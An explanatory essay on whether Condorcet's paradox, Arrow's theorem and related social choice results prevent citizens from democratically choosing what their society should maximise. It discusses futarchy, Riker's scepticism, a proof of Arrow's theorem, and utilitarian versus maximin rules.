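# Do social choice impossibility theorems limit democratic choice of what a society optimises?

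## Collective objectives, majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory studies how the preferences of many people can combine into one collective ranking or decision. Its two best-known results are negative. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting over three or more options can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result, that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a small set of conditions that each seem modest. Both results hold for any options that people may rank differently, such as candidates, budgets or distributions of income, so they also apply to the measures by which a society might judge its success. Several writers have proposed that citizens choose such a measure and leave experts or markets to find the policies that raise it.

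Optimising here means picking a quantity, estimating how each available policy would affect it, and adopting the policy with the highest estimate. Economists routinely do this on paper. The economist Charles Manski explains in *What is the General Welfare?* (2025) that they assume a social welfare function, a formula that assigns a number to each state of society, and look for the policy that makes the number largest. The United States Constitution twice names the general welfare as a goal but never defines it, and Americans disagree about what it includes, so economists have had to suppose a function themselves. Manski warns that some suppose one that justifies the policies they already favour. Even a well-meant choice can leave out a great deal. Leading models of climate policy, for example, weigh the cost of cutting emissions against lost world output, and so count a dollar of output the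 same whoever receives it. In 1970, Amartya Sen likened optimising "an arbitrary objective function for a society" to singing romantic songs about an abstract motherland (quoted in an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking). Letting citizens choose the function would be one way to make it less arbitrary.

### What citizens might choose

A metric is a measured quantity, such as median income or healthy life years (the years a person can expect to live in good health). An index combines several metrics into one number, with weights that sum to one and set how much each metric counts. The collective objective is the metric or index a society has decided to maximise. Citizens could have a say at four points.

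Voters could pick one metric from a list. The ballot would be short and the result easy to understand, but everything else would then count only so far as it improves the chosen metric. For example, a society that maximises median income would protect its rivers only if dirty rivers lowered median income.

Citizens could set the weights of an index. Suppose income, health and environment are each scored from 0 to 1, and that policy P would bring them to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, while policy Q would bring them to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, P scores 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.61 and Q scores 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.62, so Q wins. If a tenth of the total weight moves from health to income, P wins by 0.64 to 0.62. Modest disagreements about weights can therefore decide which policy a society gets.

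They could instead set targets for several metrics, such as unemployment under 5% and life expectancy over 82. This doesn't require deciding how many jobs a year of life is worth. But targets only divide policies into those that meet all of them and those that miss at least one, and several policies may fall into either group.

Citizens could instead vote directly on policies, as in a referendum on a carbon tax. They must then judge ends and means together, so a voter who cares about the climate may still vote against the tax because they doubt it would work.

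A legislature can choose a policy through its choice of welfare index. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2000), describes a legislature that wants a certain road and adds to its welfare formula a term that takes a large value if the road exists and zero otherwise. Any honest forecaster must then agree that building the road would raise measured welfare. Hanson would let courts strike down such terms and otherwise relies on public scandal to discourage them.

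### Futarchy

Hanson's paper sets out the most developed scheme for separating the choice of an objective from the choice of policies, which he calls futarchy. Elected representatives define national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact, and betting markets pick the policies. Under the basic rule in his short manifesto, *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would increase expected national welfare.

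The estimate comes from conditional bets. Let W be national welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, N a new proposal and Q the status quo. Traders buy and sell an asset that pays W dollars, and all these trades are cancelled unless N becomes law. Traders therefore need to consider only the futures in which N passes, so a price of 62 cents implies that they expect welfare of about 0.62 in those futures. A parallel market does the same for Q. If its price is 58 cents, expected welfare is higher given N than given Q, or E[W|N] > E[W|Q], and N becomes law if the gap is wide enough and lasts long enough to count as clear. Hanson's fuller version of the rule adds a veto, under which the proposal fails if prices in another market clearly imply that N would lower welfare as the legislature will define it after a set delay, such as a year. The veto guards against bugs in the welfare formula, because a trader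 who spots one can bet that the legislature will soon correct it.

Hanson begins with gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, and calls the improved measure "GDP+". His simplest candidate is an average of the square root of GDP over all future years, with later years discounted by a few percent annually. The square root makes each further unit of output count for less than the one before. A richer version would add up separate square roots for different regions, ethnic groups, ages or income levels, or would include lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. Hanson argues that the legislature could build the number piece by piece, in answer to the worry that no single number could capture everything a nation values. Members who want a change would point to choices that the new formula gets right and the old one gets wrong, opponents would look for the reverse,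 and the house would vote on which errors to accept.

In a later post, *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson lists five ways of choosing the function that trades the measured quantities off against each other. He considers having an elected legislature amend an existing formula the most conservative option, because legislatures already make most other decisions.

A society could remove the vote altogether by maximising the market value of the nation. Citizenships would become tradeable, and the measure would be the total value of citizenships, real estate and any other national assets with a market price. Hanson compares a nation run this way to an apartment complex that maximises its rents minus its expenses. In *What Is Liberal Futarchy?* he gives a reason to take asset prices seriously. People who find it hard to achieve their ends in a place, and can easily leave, will go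 elsewhere and stop bidding up what is for sale there. But prices reflect what people are able to pay as well as what they want. Manski criticises cost-benefit analysis that adds up willingness to pay because it gives more weight to the welfare of the rich, and this objection applies equally to the market value of a nation.

Another route is to build the objective from simple comparisons. Officials would repeatedly draw two packages of outcomes at random, each with its own levels of income, unemployment and so on, and ask a randomly chosen citizen which is better. They would then fit a function that predicts the answers, much as in machine learning. Citizens would not need to state weights or understand the function.

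In the most demanding version, every citizen supplies a complete welfare function over the measured quantities. Each function must return a number between 0 and 1, and the collective objective is the sum of these functions. Hanson expects many organisations to offer help writing them, and to charge citizens for the extra cost if their functions are expensive to compute.

The last of the five comes from *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (2016), who thinks that voting on values keeps the weakest part of democracy. Once a year each citizen would rate the past year from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best possible. Hanson's post describes the measure as the sum of these ratings, but Merkle divides the sum by the number of citizens. If a country grows from ten million people with an average rating of 0.60 to eleven million with an average of 0.56, the sum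 rises from 6.0 million to 6.16 million even though the average has fallen. To take account of the future, Merkle sets welfare in year *i* equal to 5% of that year's average rating plus 95% of welfare in year *i* + 1. This is a weighted sum of the averages from year *i* onward, with weights that fade over roughly twenty years.

Hanson polled readers on the choice, and the legislature was the most popular option, followed by market value and then the fitted function. He also notes that under all five options, every change in the official measure creates a new kind of betting asset, and the old ones stay in circulation until someone has measured all the future quantities they refer to. A futarchy therefore has a practical reason to keep its objective stable.

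*Optimocracy*, unlike some other schemes for governing by metrics, doesn't let citizens choose what to optimise. It sets median income and healthy life years as the goals in advance, then uses statistical comparisons of thousands of jurisdictions to find the policies that predict above-average results on both. Politicians still decide, but the scheme's operators would publish a recommendation before every major vote and steer campaign money to the politicians who follow the evidence most closely.

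### A majority cycle among metrics

Now suppose citizens choose by majority vote from a list of three metrics. The electorate has three groups of equal size.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | income | health | environment |
| Group 2 | health | environment | income |
| Group 3 | environment | income | health |

In a vote between income and health, groups 1 and 3 prefer income, so it wins by two to one. Health beats environment by the same margin, with the votes of groups 1 and 2. But environment beats income by two to one, with the votes of groups 2 and 3, even though income beat health and health beat environment.

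This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with metrics in place of candidates. Each group has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, and there is no Condorcet winner, that is, an option that beats every other in a two-way vote.

A cycle is a particular problem for anyone who wants something to maximise, because an objective assigns a number to each option. If W is how good the electorate finds each metric as a goal, the three votes require W(income) > W(health) > W(environment) > W(income), which no numbers satisfy.

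A society could still hold votes and declare a result, but the result would depend on the order of the votes. If people vote first between income and health, and then between the winner and environment, environment becomes the objective. If the first vote is between health and environment, income wins the second. If it is between environment and income, health wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose any of the three.

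A legislature that amends its welfare measure step by step, as in Hanson's main proposal, could replace income with environment, environment with health, and health with income, each time with two-thirds of the votes, and end where it began. Hanson grants that democracies are open to this kind of instability in theory, but observes that it does not seem to be a large problem in practice. He adds that voters' ignorance may be part of the reason, in which case a system that informs them better could make the instability worse. To address this, he proposes a large legislature whose members serve staggered terms and which may move more slowly than today's legislatures.

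### Arrow's five conditions

One might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. Arrow's approach was to consider all rules at once. He wrote down what a satisfactory rule should do and asked which rules do it. The options can be anything on which people have preferences, so metrics will serve. A profile is the list of everyone's rankings, one for each person, and an aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any admissible profile into a collective ranking. In symbols, the rule is a function *f* that takes the individual rankings R₁, …, Rₙ and returns a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that has since become standard:

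1. Unrestricted domain. The rule must work for every possible profile. With three metrics, and ties allowed, one person can have 13 different rankings and three people can produce 2,197 profiles; the rule may not refuse any of them, including the one in the table above.
2. Social ordering. The result must always be a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties. If the collective ranking puts income above health and health above environment, it must put income above environment.
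3. The Pareto condition. If every citizen prefers health to income, the collective ranking puts health above income.
4. The independence condition. The collective ranking of income and health depends only on how citizens rank those two. A change of mind about the environment cannot alter it.
5. Non-dictatorship. There is no citizen whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, so no one person's preference for health over income settles the matter in every profile, whatever the others think.

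Arrow's theorem is that with a finite number of people and more than two options, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions. The proof shows that any rule satisfying the first four has a dictator. The difficulty disappears when people vote on only two metrics, because a majority vote between two options cannot produce a cycle.

Each condition rules out a familiar way of ranking objectives. Majority voting satisfies the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship, but fails because it cycles for some profiles of individual preferences. A constitution that always ranked income above health and health above environment, whatever people preferred, would meet every condition except Pareto, because it would still rank income first even if everyone came to prefer health.

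The independence condition is the hardest to grasp, but a points system shows what it forbids. Suppose each group in the table gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third, a method named after Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary. Every metric gets three points, and this tie is at least a legitimate ranking. Then suppose group 2 comes to care more about the environment and ranks it first, with health second and income still last. Environment rises to four points, income stays at three and health drops to two. Income is now above health in the collective ranking, although no group has changed its view of income against health. Whether that is a defect is debatable. Group 2's new ranking does give some information about how it sees health, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how little anyone has written to justify the condition, given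 its fame.

"Dictator", too, is a technical term. It means someone whose preferences the collective ranking matches, whether or not that person has any power. The encyclopedia gives the example of a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the opinion of whoever sits closest. He is on the winning side of every majority vote and so counts as a dictator, though he leads nobody. The example depends on a restricted set of profiles. When every profile is possible, a dictator must also prevail when everyone else holds the opposite view, so the term is more apt.

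Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can be guaranteed to meet all five conditions whatever people turn out to prefer. It does not imply that every electorate has cyclic majorities, or that any particular vote on metrics will go wrong.

### Order and strength of preference

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input. Rankings are ordinal information, which means they give the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. A citizen who would divide 100 points as 60 for income, 39 for health and 1 for environment submits the same ranking as one who would divide them 35, 33 and 32. Cardinal information would distinguish these two citizens because it includes the relative strength of each preference.

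Arrow deliberately left out the strength of people's preferences. He thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another, because nothing determines how strongly one person must want something to offset another person's wanting the opposite. Judging whether one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss is called an interpersonal comparison. Anyone willing to make such comparisons can break the cycle in the table. Suppose the groups divide their points as follows.

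| | Income | Health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 39 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Group 3 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 114 | 86 |

Ranked by total points, health comes first, then income, then environment, and a ranking by totals cannot contain a cycle. But the sum is meaningful only if a point from group 1 represents as much as a point from group 3, and the points alone do not show this.

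Hanson's five ways differ on this. Members of a legislature vote yes or no on each amendment, which gives the kind of ordinal information Arrow had in mind. The schemes that add up citizens' own functions, or their ratings of the year, use numbers and treat a tenth of the scale as worth the same for every citizen. Merkle defends this as equal treatment and leaves to others the "rather philosophical question" of what the resulting figure means. The scheme based on a nation's market value makes the comparison in money.

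Any of these procedures will produce some objective. Drawing a metric at random would also produce one, and would never cycle, but the result might suit almost nobody. The disagreement is over two further questions. The first is whether citizens can choose the objective, in the sense that the result depends on what they want rather than on the order of the votes or on which other metrics were on the list. The second is whether, if they can, any single objective represents them when they differ over what a good society would have more of.

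## The view that no collective objective exists

On the most sceptical view, citizens cannot choose what their society should maximise, because there is nothing they collectively want maximised. They can hold a vote, but the result depends as much on the voting rule as on the voters. The political scientist William Riker made this case about democratic decisions in general in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), which introduced many political scientists to Arrow's theorem.

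Riker used "populism" to mean the belief that voting reveals a popular will and that government ought to carry it out. He thought that this ideal fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". As Ingham (2013) explains in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, the results of social choice theory seemed to show that phrases such as "the will of the majority" often refer to nothing. Someone who plans to maximise whatever the people want maximised is a populist in Riker's sense, because they assume that the objective exists before anyone counts the votes and that a fair count will find it.

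### One electorate, three objectives

Nine citizens must choose income, health or environment as their society's objective.

| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | income | health | environment |
| Three | environment | health | income |
| Two | health | environment | income |

Under plurality, the rule in most British and American elections, each citizen names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Income wins with four votes, against three for environment and two for health. A run-off holds a second vote between the top two. The two citizens who wanted health then vote for environment, which beats income by five to four. Pairwise majority voting picks health, the Condorcet winner, because it beats income by five to four and environment by six to three. The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, also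 picks health, with 11 points to 8 for each of the others.

Majorities prefer health to environment, environment to income, and health to income, so the majority ranking has no cycle. Everyone votes honestly, and nobody's preferences change. Yet familiar voting rules produce three different objectives, and plurality picks income, which would lose a two-way vote against either of the others.

Riker wrote that even an observer who could see every voter's true tastes could not predict the collective choice without also knowing the method of counting (quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014, *Empirical social choice*). He retold a case in which scientists ranked possible flight paths for the 1977 Mariner Jupiter/Saturn mission, later renamed Voyager. Of four voting procedures applied to their rankings, two picked one set of flight paths and two picked another. Plurality voting would have picked a third.

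The outcome depends on the list of options as well as the rule. If the nine citizens vote only on income and environment, environment wins by five to four. If someone adds health to the ballot and the rule is plurality, income wins, although no citizen has changed their view of income and environment. Riker coined the word "heresthetics" for winning by changing the structure of a decision instead of people's minds. A politician might control the order of votes, vote insincerely or bring in a new issue that splits the existing majority.

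Letting the citizens choose the rule first does not solve the problem, because those who can foresee the results will favour whichever rule delivers the metric they want. Four of them will rank plurality first, the Borda count second and the run-off third. Three will rank the run-off first, then Borda, then plurality, and the remaining two will rank Borda first, then the run-off, then plurality. These rankings match the original table, with rules in place of metrics. A plurality vote on the rules therefore selects plurality, a run-off selects the run-off, and a Borda count selects the Borda count.

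A better answer to Riker is that some rules are worse than others. Health has a good claim to be what these nine people want, since it beats each rival in a head-to-head vote, and plurality misses it because it counts only first choices. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports two studies that support this answer. Using simulated data based on English elections from 1992 to 2010, Nicholas Miller found that plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of cases, while two rules that eliminate candidates in stages almost always elected it. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman compared 14 rules on simulated elections and found that plurality was among the three that did worst. Much of the disagreement between rules may therefore come from a few bad ones. To show that the outcome is arbitrary, Riker needed a reason to think that no rule could be the standard for judging the rest, and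 he took that reason from Arrow.

### A proof of Arrow's theorem

This proof is based on UC San Diego's lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011), which adapt a proof by Amartya Sen. It applies to any aggregation rule that accepts every profile, always returns a ranking, and satisfies the Pareto and independence conditions. A group of citizens is decisive over income against health if the collective ranking puts income above health whenever everyone in the group does, whatever everyone else prefers. The proof shows that every such rule has a decisive group of one.

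It begins by showing that a group able to decide the ranking of one pair of metrics can decide the ranking of every pair. Suppose that society ranks income above health whenever all members of a group G do, even if everyone outside G wants the opposite. Now suppose that the members of G rank income first, health second and environment third, while everyone else ranks health above both other metrics and may rank income and environment in any way.

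1. The collective ranking puts income above health, because G gets its way on that pair.
2. It puts health above environment, because everyone agrees on that.
3. It puts income above environment, because a ranking cannot do otherwise after the first two steps.

This result does not depend on how the outsiders rank income and environment. By the independence condition, the collective ranking of income and environment depends only on how people rank those two. The result therefore holds in every profile where G's members prefer income to environment, so G is decisive over that pair.

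G can also replace the winning metric, income, just as it replaced the losing one, health. Suppose its members rank environment first, income second and health third, while the outsiders put both environment and health above income. Everyone prefers environment to income, and G secures income above health, so the collective ranking must put environment above health, whatever the outsiders think about that pair. Repeating the two replacements makes G decisive over every pair of the three metrics, in either direction, and over every pair on a longer list.

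The rest of the proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. We divide the group into two parts and give everyone the preferences from Condorcet's cycle.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the group | income | health | environment |
| The other part | health | environment | income |
| Everyone else | environment | income | health |

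The whole group prefers health to environment, so the collective ranking puts health above environment. If the ranking also puts income above environment, the people in the top row have prevailed against everyone else, because only they prefer income to environment. Being decisive over one pair means being decisive over every pair, so they are decisive on their own. If the ranking does not put income above environment, then income is level with environment or below it, and so below health. Only the people in the middle row prefer health to income, so in this case they are decisive.

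The Pareto condition makes the electorate as a whole decisive, meaning that it gets its way whenever it is unanimous. When a decisive group of two or more people is divided in two, one of the parts is also decisive. Dividing the decisive part again and again removes at least one person each time, so a finite electorate eventually shrinks to a single citizen who is decisive over every pair of alternatives and is therefore a dictator in Arrow's sense.

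### From the theorem to Riker's conclusion

Riker went further than the theorem. He argued that every voting method violates some reasonable standard of fairness or accuracy, and that different methods can produce different results from the same voters. He concluded that the result is sometimes "as much an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as of what people want, and that usually nobody can be sure when this is so.

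Insincere voting makes the uncertainty worse. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more possible winners and no limit on what people may prefer, any rule that picks a single winner either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. A few voters can gain this way in the run-off among the nine citizens. If two of the four who favour income vote for health in the first round, health has four votes, environment three and income two. Health then beats environment by six to three, and the supporters of income get their second choice instead of their last. Someone who saw only the first-round ballots would conclude that four citizens wanted health most, when only two did.

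Riker argued that manipulated results are meaningless because they are manipulated, and that honest results are meaningless because no one can tell them apart from manipulated ones. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, an essay that quotes this argument, objects that it treats a possibility as a fact. The objection is a good one, because a rule that fails for some profiles may work well for the profile a society actually has, and doubt about whether a result is sound does not make it unsound. How often the bad profiles occur is an empirical question, and the political theorist Gerry Mackie has disputed Riker's historical examples one by one.

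Riker kept a modest role for elections under what he called the liberal view of democracy, in which "the function of voting is to control officials, and no more". *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (Patty and Penn, 2014) summarises two gaps that Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn found in his argument. First, institutions such as committees and fixed agendas can narrow the range of possible outcomes considerably, so popular decisions need not be arbitrary (though Riker thought that institutions inherit the instability of the preferences behind them). Second, Riker gave no theoretical reason why limits on elected officials should produce less arbitrary outcomes than direct votes do.

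Riker's liberal view would still allow a legislature to define national welfare, as in futarchy. Citizens could vote out members whose welfare measure they disliked. But the measure would depend on the particular legislature and its rules, and nobody could claim it was what the people wanted.

### Whether a society needs a ranking

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was wrong to expect consistent preferences from a society. A person whose preferences run in a circle has made some kind of mistake, but Buchanan held that a society has no preferences to get wrong. He traced both voting and markets to an individualism that "presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day*).

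Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, treat a group decision as whatever results when individual choices go through an agreed procedure. They see no reason to expect these results to form a rational order, or to think it desirable that they should. If they are right, a majority cycle is not a failure, because different majorities won different votes and each vote was fair.

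This argument defends voting against Arrow but offers little to anyone who wants a collective objective. Buchanan denies that there is a social ranking to find, so he reaches Riker's negative conclusion without a theorem. Buchanan and Tullock allow that an observer might set goals for a group and judge its decisions by them. They think this could be useful if people widely share the goals and accept some way of settling conflicts between those goals. But they add that the approach has little room for people who seek different things from politics. This limits its use for choosing objectives, because a vote on them is needed mainly where people seek different things.

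Arrow answered Buchanan in the second edition of his book, in 1963, with a new reason for wanting a ranking, which is that it makes a choice independent of the path that leads to it. Charles Plott developed the idea ten years later. If a committee draws up shortlists from a list of metrics, picks the best from each and then chooses among its picks, its choice is path independent when the result does not depend on how it drew up the shortlists. In Condorcet's cycle, the result does depend on the shortlists, just as it depends on the order of votes. The committee ends up with income if it pairs health with income on one shortlist and with environment on the other, but with health if it pairs environment with each of the other two. Someone who shares Buchanan's individualism can still object to a national objective that depends on how the shortlists were drawn up.

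Plott also found that path independence does not require a full ranking. Society's strict preferences must be transitive, so if it ranks income above health and health above environment, it must rank income above environment. Ties need not be transitive, so society could tie income with health and health with environment, yet rank income above environment. Sen had already shown in 1969 that some rules satisfy this weaker requirement together with Arrow's other conditions. One such rule ranks a metric above another only if at least one citizen prefers it and none prefers the reverse, and otherwise declares a tie. This rule ties all three metrics for the nine citizens, because they disagree about every pair.

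Gibbard proved in 1969 that every rule of this kind is an oligarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means there is a group of people such that society strictly prefers one option to another whenever all of them do, and never when any member strictly prefers the other. If the group has only one member, that person is a dictator. Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block a measure. If the oligarchs are numerous and diverse, almost everything ends in a tie. If they are few, everyone else can influence the result only where the oligarchs neither agree nor object.

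The proof of Arrow's theorem helps to explain why oligarchs replace the dictator when only strict preferences have to be transitive. Piggins (2017), in *Sen’s proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that a group decisive over one pair of options is then still decisive over every pair. However, the proof that decisive groups shrink requires ties to be transitive too, because it must cover the case where income and environment are tied. Without that requirement, power may stay with several people, each of whom has a veto.

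The weaker requirement is also of little use for optimising, because a society needs transitive ties to have a single number to maximise. If income scores the same as health, and health the same as environment, then income cannot score higher than environment.

### One society, one set of preferences

Arrow wanted a rule that could handle any preferences citizens might have. The economist Ian Little replied in 1952 that if tastes changed there would be "a new world and a new order", and that the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Paul Samuelson took a similar view in defending the social welfare function W(u₁, …, uₙ), which Abram Bergson had introduced in 1938 and which turns the well-being of *n* people into one number. The function needs only the preferences that people actually have. Arrow's independence condition restricts how the collective ranking may differ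 between one profile, or set of citizens' preferences, and another. On this approach there is only one profile, so the condition has no effect and Arrow's theorem does not apply.

How much this helps depends on what a society is trying to do. If it needs one objective for its citizens' current preferences, imagined profiles may well be irrelevant. But a society designing a procedure for regular use, such as a vote every few years on the weights of an index, cannot know what future voters will want. Arrow considered many profiles for this reason.

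In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the impossibility theorem for a single profile. They replaced the independence condition with neutrality, which requires the collective ranking to treat two pairs alike if the people who prefer A to B are exactly those who prefer C to D, and the people who prefer B to A are exactly those who prefer D to C. If there is enough disagreement within the profile, there must again be a dictator.

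Samuelson ridiculed the neutrality condition with an example about sharing chocolate. In a simple version, Peter and Paul divide ten chocolates, and each wants as many as possible. Moving one chocolate from Peter to Paul pleases Paul and displeases Peter, whether Peter has all ten or only one left. Because the preferences follow the same pattern in both cases, neutrality requires a society that approves of the first transfer to approve of the second. Samuelson wrote of a similar case, "One need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

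He was right to reject neutrality, and without it the single-profile theorems do not undermine his position. But a judgment about equality distinguishes the two transfers, and someone has to bring that judgment to the welfare function because the list of who prefers what does not supply it. A result in the UC San Diego notes shows how much freedom this leaves. An allocation is efficient if no change could help one person without hurting another. Every efficient allocation maximises some welfare function, provided that the function can count each person's well-being as heavily as necessary. Similarly, one could write down a welfare function for the nine citizens that favours income, another that favours health and a third that favours environment, without overriding any unanimous preference. Riker's heirs can therefore accept that collective objectives exist, in the sense that economists can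 construct them, while denying that citizens' preferences determine which one is right.

Samuelson left that choice to society. As Manski points out, neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has made it for the United States, and economists have filled the gap with assumptions that leave out much of the disagreement among citizens. James Mirrlees's theory of the best income tax, for example, assumes that everyone has the same preferences between consumption and leisure and differs only in their ability to earn. Real citizens may also care how income is distributed, or whether a policy is right regardless of its effects. They may even hold views about how a society should combine their preferences, which a planner decides for them by adding up everyone's well-being.

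Official bodies sometimes avoid the problem by leaving the objective vague. Manski cites a 2023 report in which a US National Academies committee wanted the move away from fossil fuels to serve equity, employment, health and public engagement while keeping costs down. The committee did not define its standard of fairness or explain what to do if these aims conflicted, so a planner could not use the report to calculate the best policy. Manski wants economists to keep using welfare functions but to include more of what people care about. But the richer and more varied the preferences, the more the result depends on how the function combines them.

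### The dispute over independence

Other critics accept that a society needs a ranking and that a rule should handle many profiles, but they reject the independence condition. Without that condition, a society can use the Borda count, which always produces a ranking and has no dictator.

Arrow's own arguments for the independence condition are not strong. He first gave the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close, and said that the choice among the survivors should not depend on voters' opinions of the dead candidate. But there an option disappears while preferences stay the same, whereas the condition concerns changes in preferences over a fixed set of options. In 1963 he added that only preferences among feasible options are observable. Mackie points out that the condition excludes much more than unobservable preferences. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would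 have ruled out using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and people could report what they thought of him.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has argued that judging fairness can require information about options other than the two being compared. In his example, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. An allocation is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. Ann will always favour a transfer of one apple and one orange from Bob to her, and Bob will always oppose it. Whether the transfer creates or removes envy depends on how each of them compares the two baskets, and therefore on what they think of another allocation, in which they swap baskets. The independence condition forbids a society to use that information when it decides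 on the transfer. Fleurbaey would replace this condition with a weaker one, which also lets a rule consider the options that each person finds exactly as good as either of the two it is comparing.

The best argument for independence is that it guards against manipulation. Patty and Penn explain that when a rule violates the condition, there is some situation in which one person can reverse the collective ranking of two options by moving a third up or down their own list. A citizen who wants income to beat health could try ranking health last, below a metric they like less. The political scientist Iain McLean warns that dropping independence brings "gross manipulability". Patty and Penn also defend the condition as a way of respecting values that have no common measure, because it stops a rule from using a third value to compare the other two. This defence suits a choice among metrics, where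 citizens may doubt that income and health belong on one scale. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the whole purpose of an index is to put them on one scale.

Giving up independence removes the obstacle Arrow found, but not the one in the nine-voter example. The Borda count is one of many ways to turn places in a ranking into points. Suppose a first place earns ten points and a last place none. If a second place earns two points, income wins with 40, and health and environment have 34 each. If a second place earns three, health wins with 41, ahead of income with 40 and environment with 36. The right number of points for a second place seems to depend on how close people's second choices come to their first, which a ranking does not record.

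## The view that measuring strength of preference makes a collective objective possible

Rankings leave out the strength of people's preferences, and Amartya Sen and many economists after him attribute Arrow's impossibility result to this missing information. If citizens also reported how strongly they prefer one metric to another, a society could weigh large gains for some people against small losses for others and combine them into a number to maximise. On this view, a collective objective can exist, but ranked ballots provide too little information to find it.

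How reasonable it is to ask for more than rankings depends on the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* suggests that an election may have to rely on rankings alone, while a planner judging how well people would fare under different policies has good reason to use richer information. A vote on what society should maximise is partly an election and partly a judgment about how well people would fare.

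### Why strength alone is not enough

In 1970 Sen replaced each person's ranking with a utility function, which assigns a number to every option. His "social welfare functionals" are rules that turn a list of these functions, one for each person, into a collective ranking. Arrow's rules are the special case in which only the order of each person's numbers matters.

Only some of the information in utility numbers is meaningful, as with temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different figures for the same weather, so it makes no sense to call one day twice as hot as another, but if the morning's rise in temperature was twice the afternoon's on one scale, it was also twice the afternoon's on the other. Sen therefore asked which changes to people's numbers would preserve the meaningful information, and required the collective ranking to stay the same under those changes. If utilities are cardinal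 but cannot be compared between people, we may multiply each person's numbers by any positive constant and add any other constant, choosing different constants for each person.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility survives in this setting. It survives because of the independence condition, which requires a rule ranking income against health to use only the numbers that people give to those two metrics. Suppose a citizen gives income 0.9 and health 0.4. Multiplying by 10 and adding 51 turns these into 60 and 55, which carry the same information. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order, so the rule must treat someone who barely prefers income exactly like someone who strongly prefers it. The rule can therefore use only the order of each person's numbers, so Arrow's theorem applies.

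Strength of preference can be measured within one person's scale only when there is a third option. For example, a citizen might think that the step from environment to health is twice as big as the step from health to income. The independence condition prevents a rule from using information about a third option when it ranks the other two. Using strength of preference therefore requires either comparing people with each other or weakening the condition.

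### Totals and the worst off

Suppose two citizens would fare as follows if their society maximised income or health.

| Objective | Citizen 1 | Citizen 2 | Total | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Health | 4 | 9 | 13 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule ranks options by the total and picks income. Maximin, a rule based on John Rawls's theory of justice, ranks them by the position of the worst-off person and picks health.

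To compare totals, we must be able to weigh one citizen's gain against another's loss, but we need not know which of them is better off. Here, citizen 1's gain of 12 from choosing income outweighs citizen 2's loss of 9. If we add 20 to both of citizen 2's numbers, both totals rise by 20 and income stays ahead by 3. But maximin switches to income, because the lowest number is now 16 under income and 4 under health.

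Maximin requires comparisons of levels, that is, of who is worse off than whom. Taking the square root of every number in the original table preserves all these comparisons, so health is still better for the worst off, by 2 to 0. But the totals become 4 for income and 5 for health, so the utilitarian choice changes to health.

If either kind of comparison is meaningful, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions. If both are meaningful, a society has to choose between rules. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed in 1978 that a few further conditions, including equal treatment of all citizens, leave only two types of rule. One ranks options by their totals, though it may use another method to break ties. The other is a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person under each option. Better measurement would not settle which type to use, because people who accept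 every number in the table may still disagree about whether to pursue income or health.

Engineers face the same choice when they automate the sharing of a scarce resource. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, consider a power grid that cannot take all the electricity from its customers' solar panels, so the operator has to cut some customers' output. If losing a unit of output harms every customer equally, the operator can minimise the total cut. If the operator can tell only who is worse off, it can minimise the largest cut. If it cannot compare customers at all, it can measure each customer's gain relative to losing all output and maximise the product of the gains. Changing the unit used to measure one customer's gain multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking of the options does not change.

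This last method avoids Sen's impossibility by weakening the independence condition so that each comparison can also depend on the benchmark. A grid has an obvious worst case to use as the benchmark, but a society choosing between income and health would have to agree on one that everyone considers worse than every option. A different benchmark could produce a different objective.

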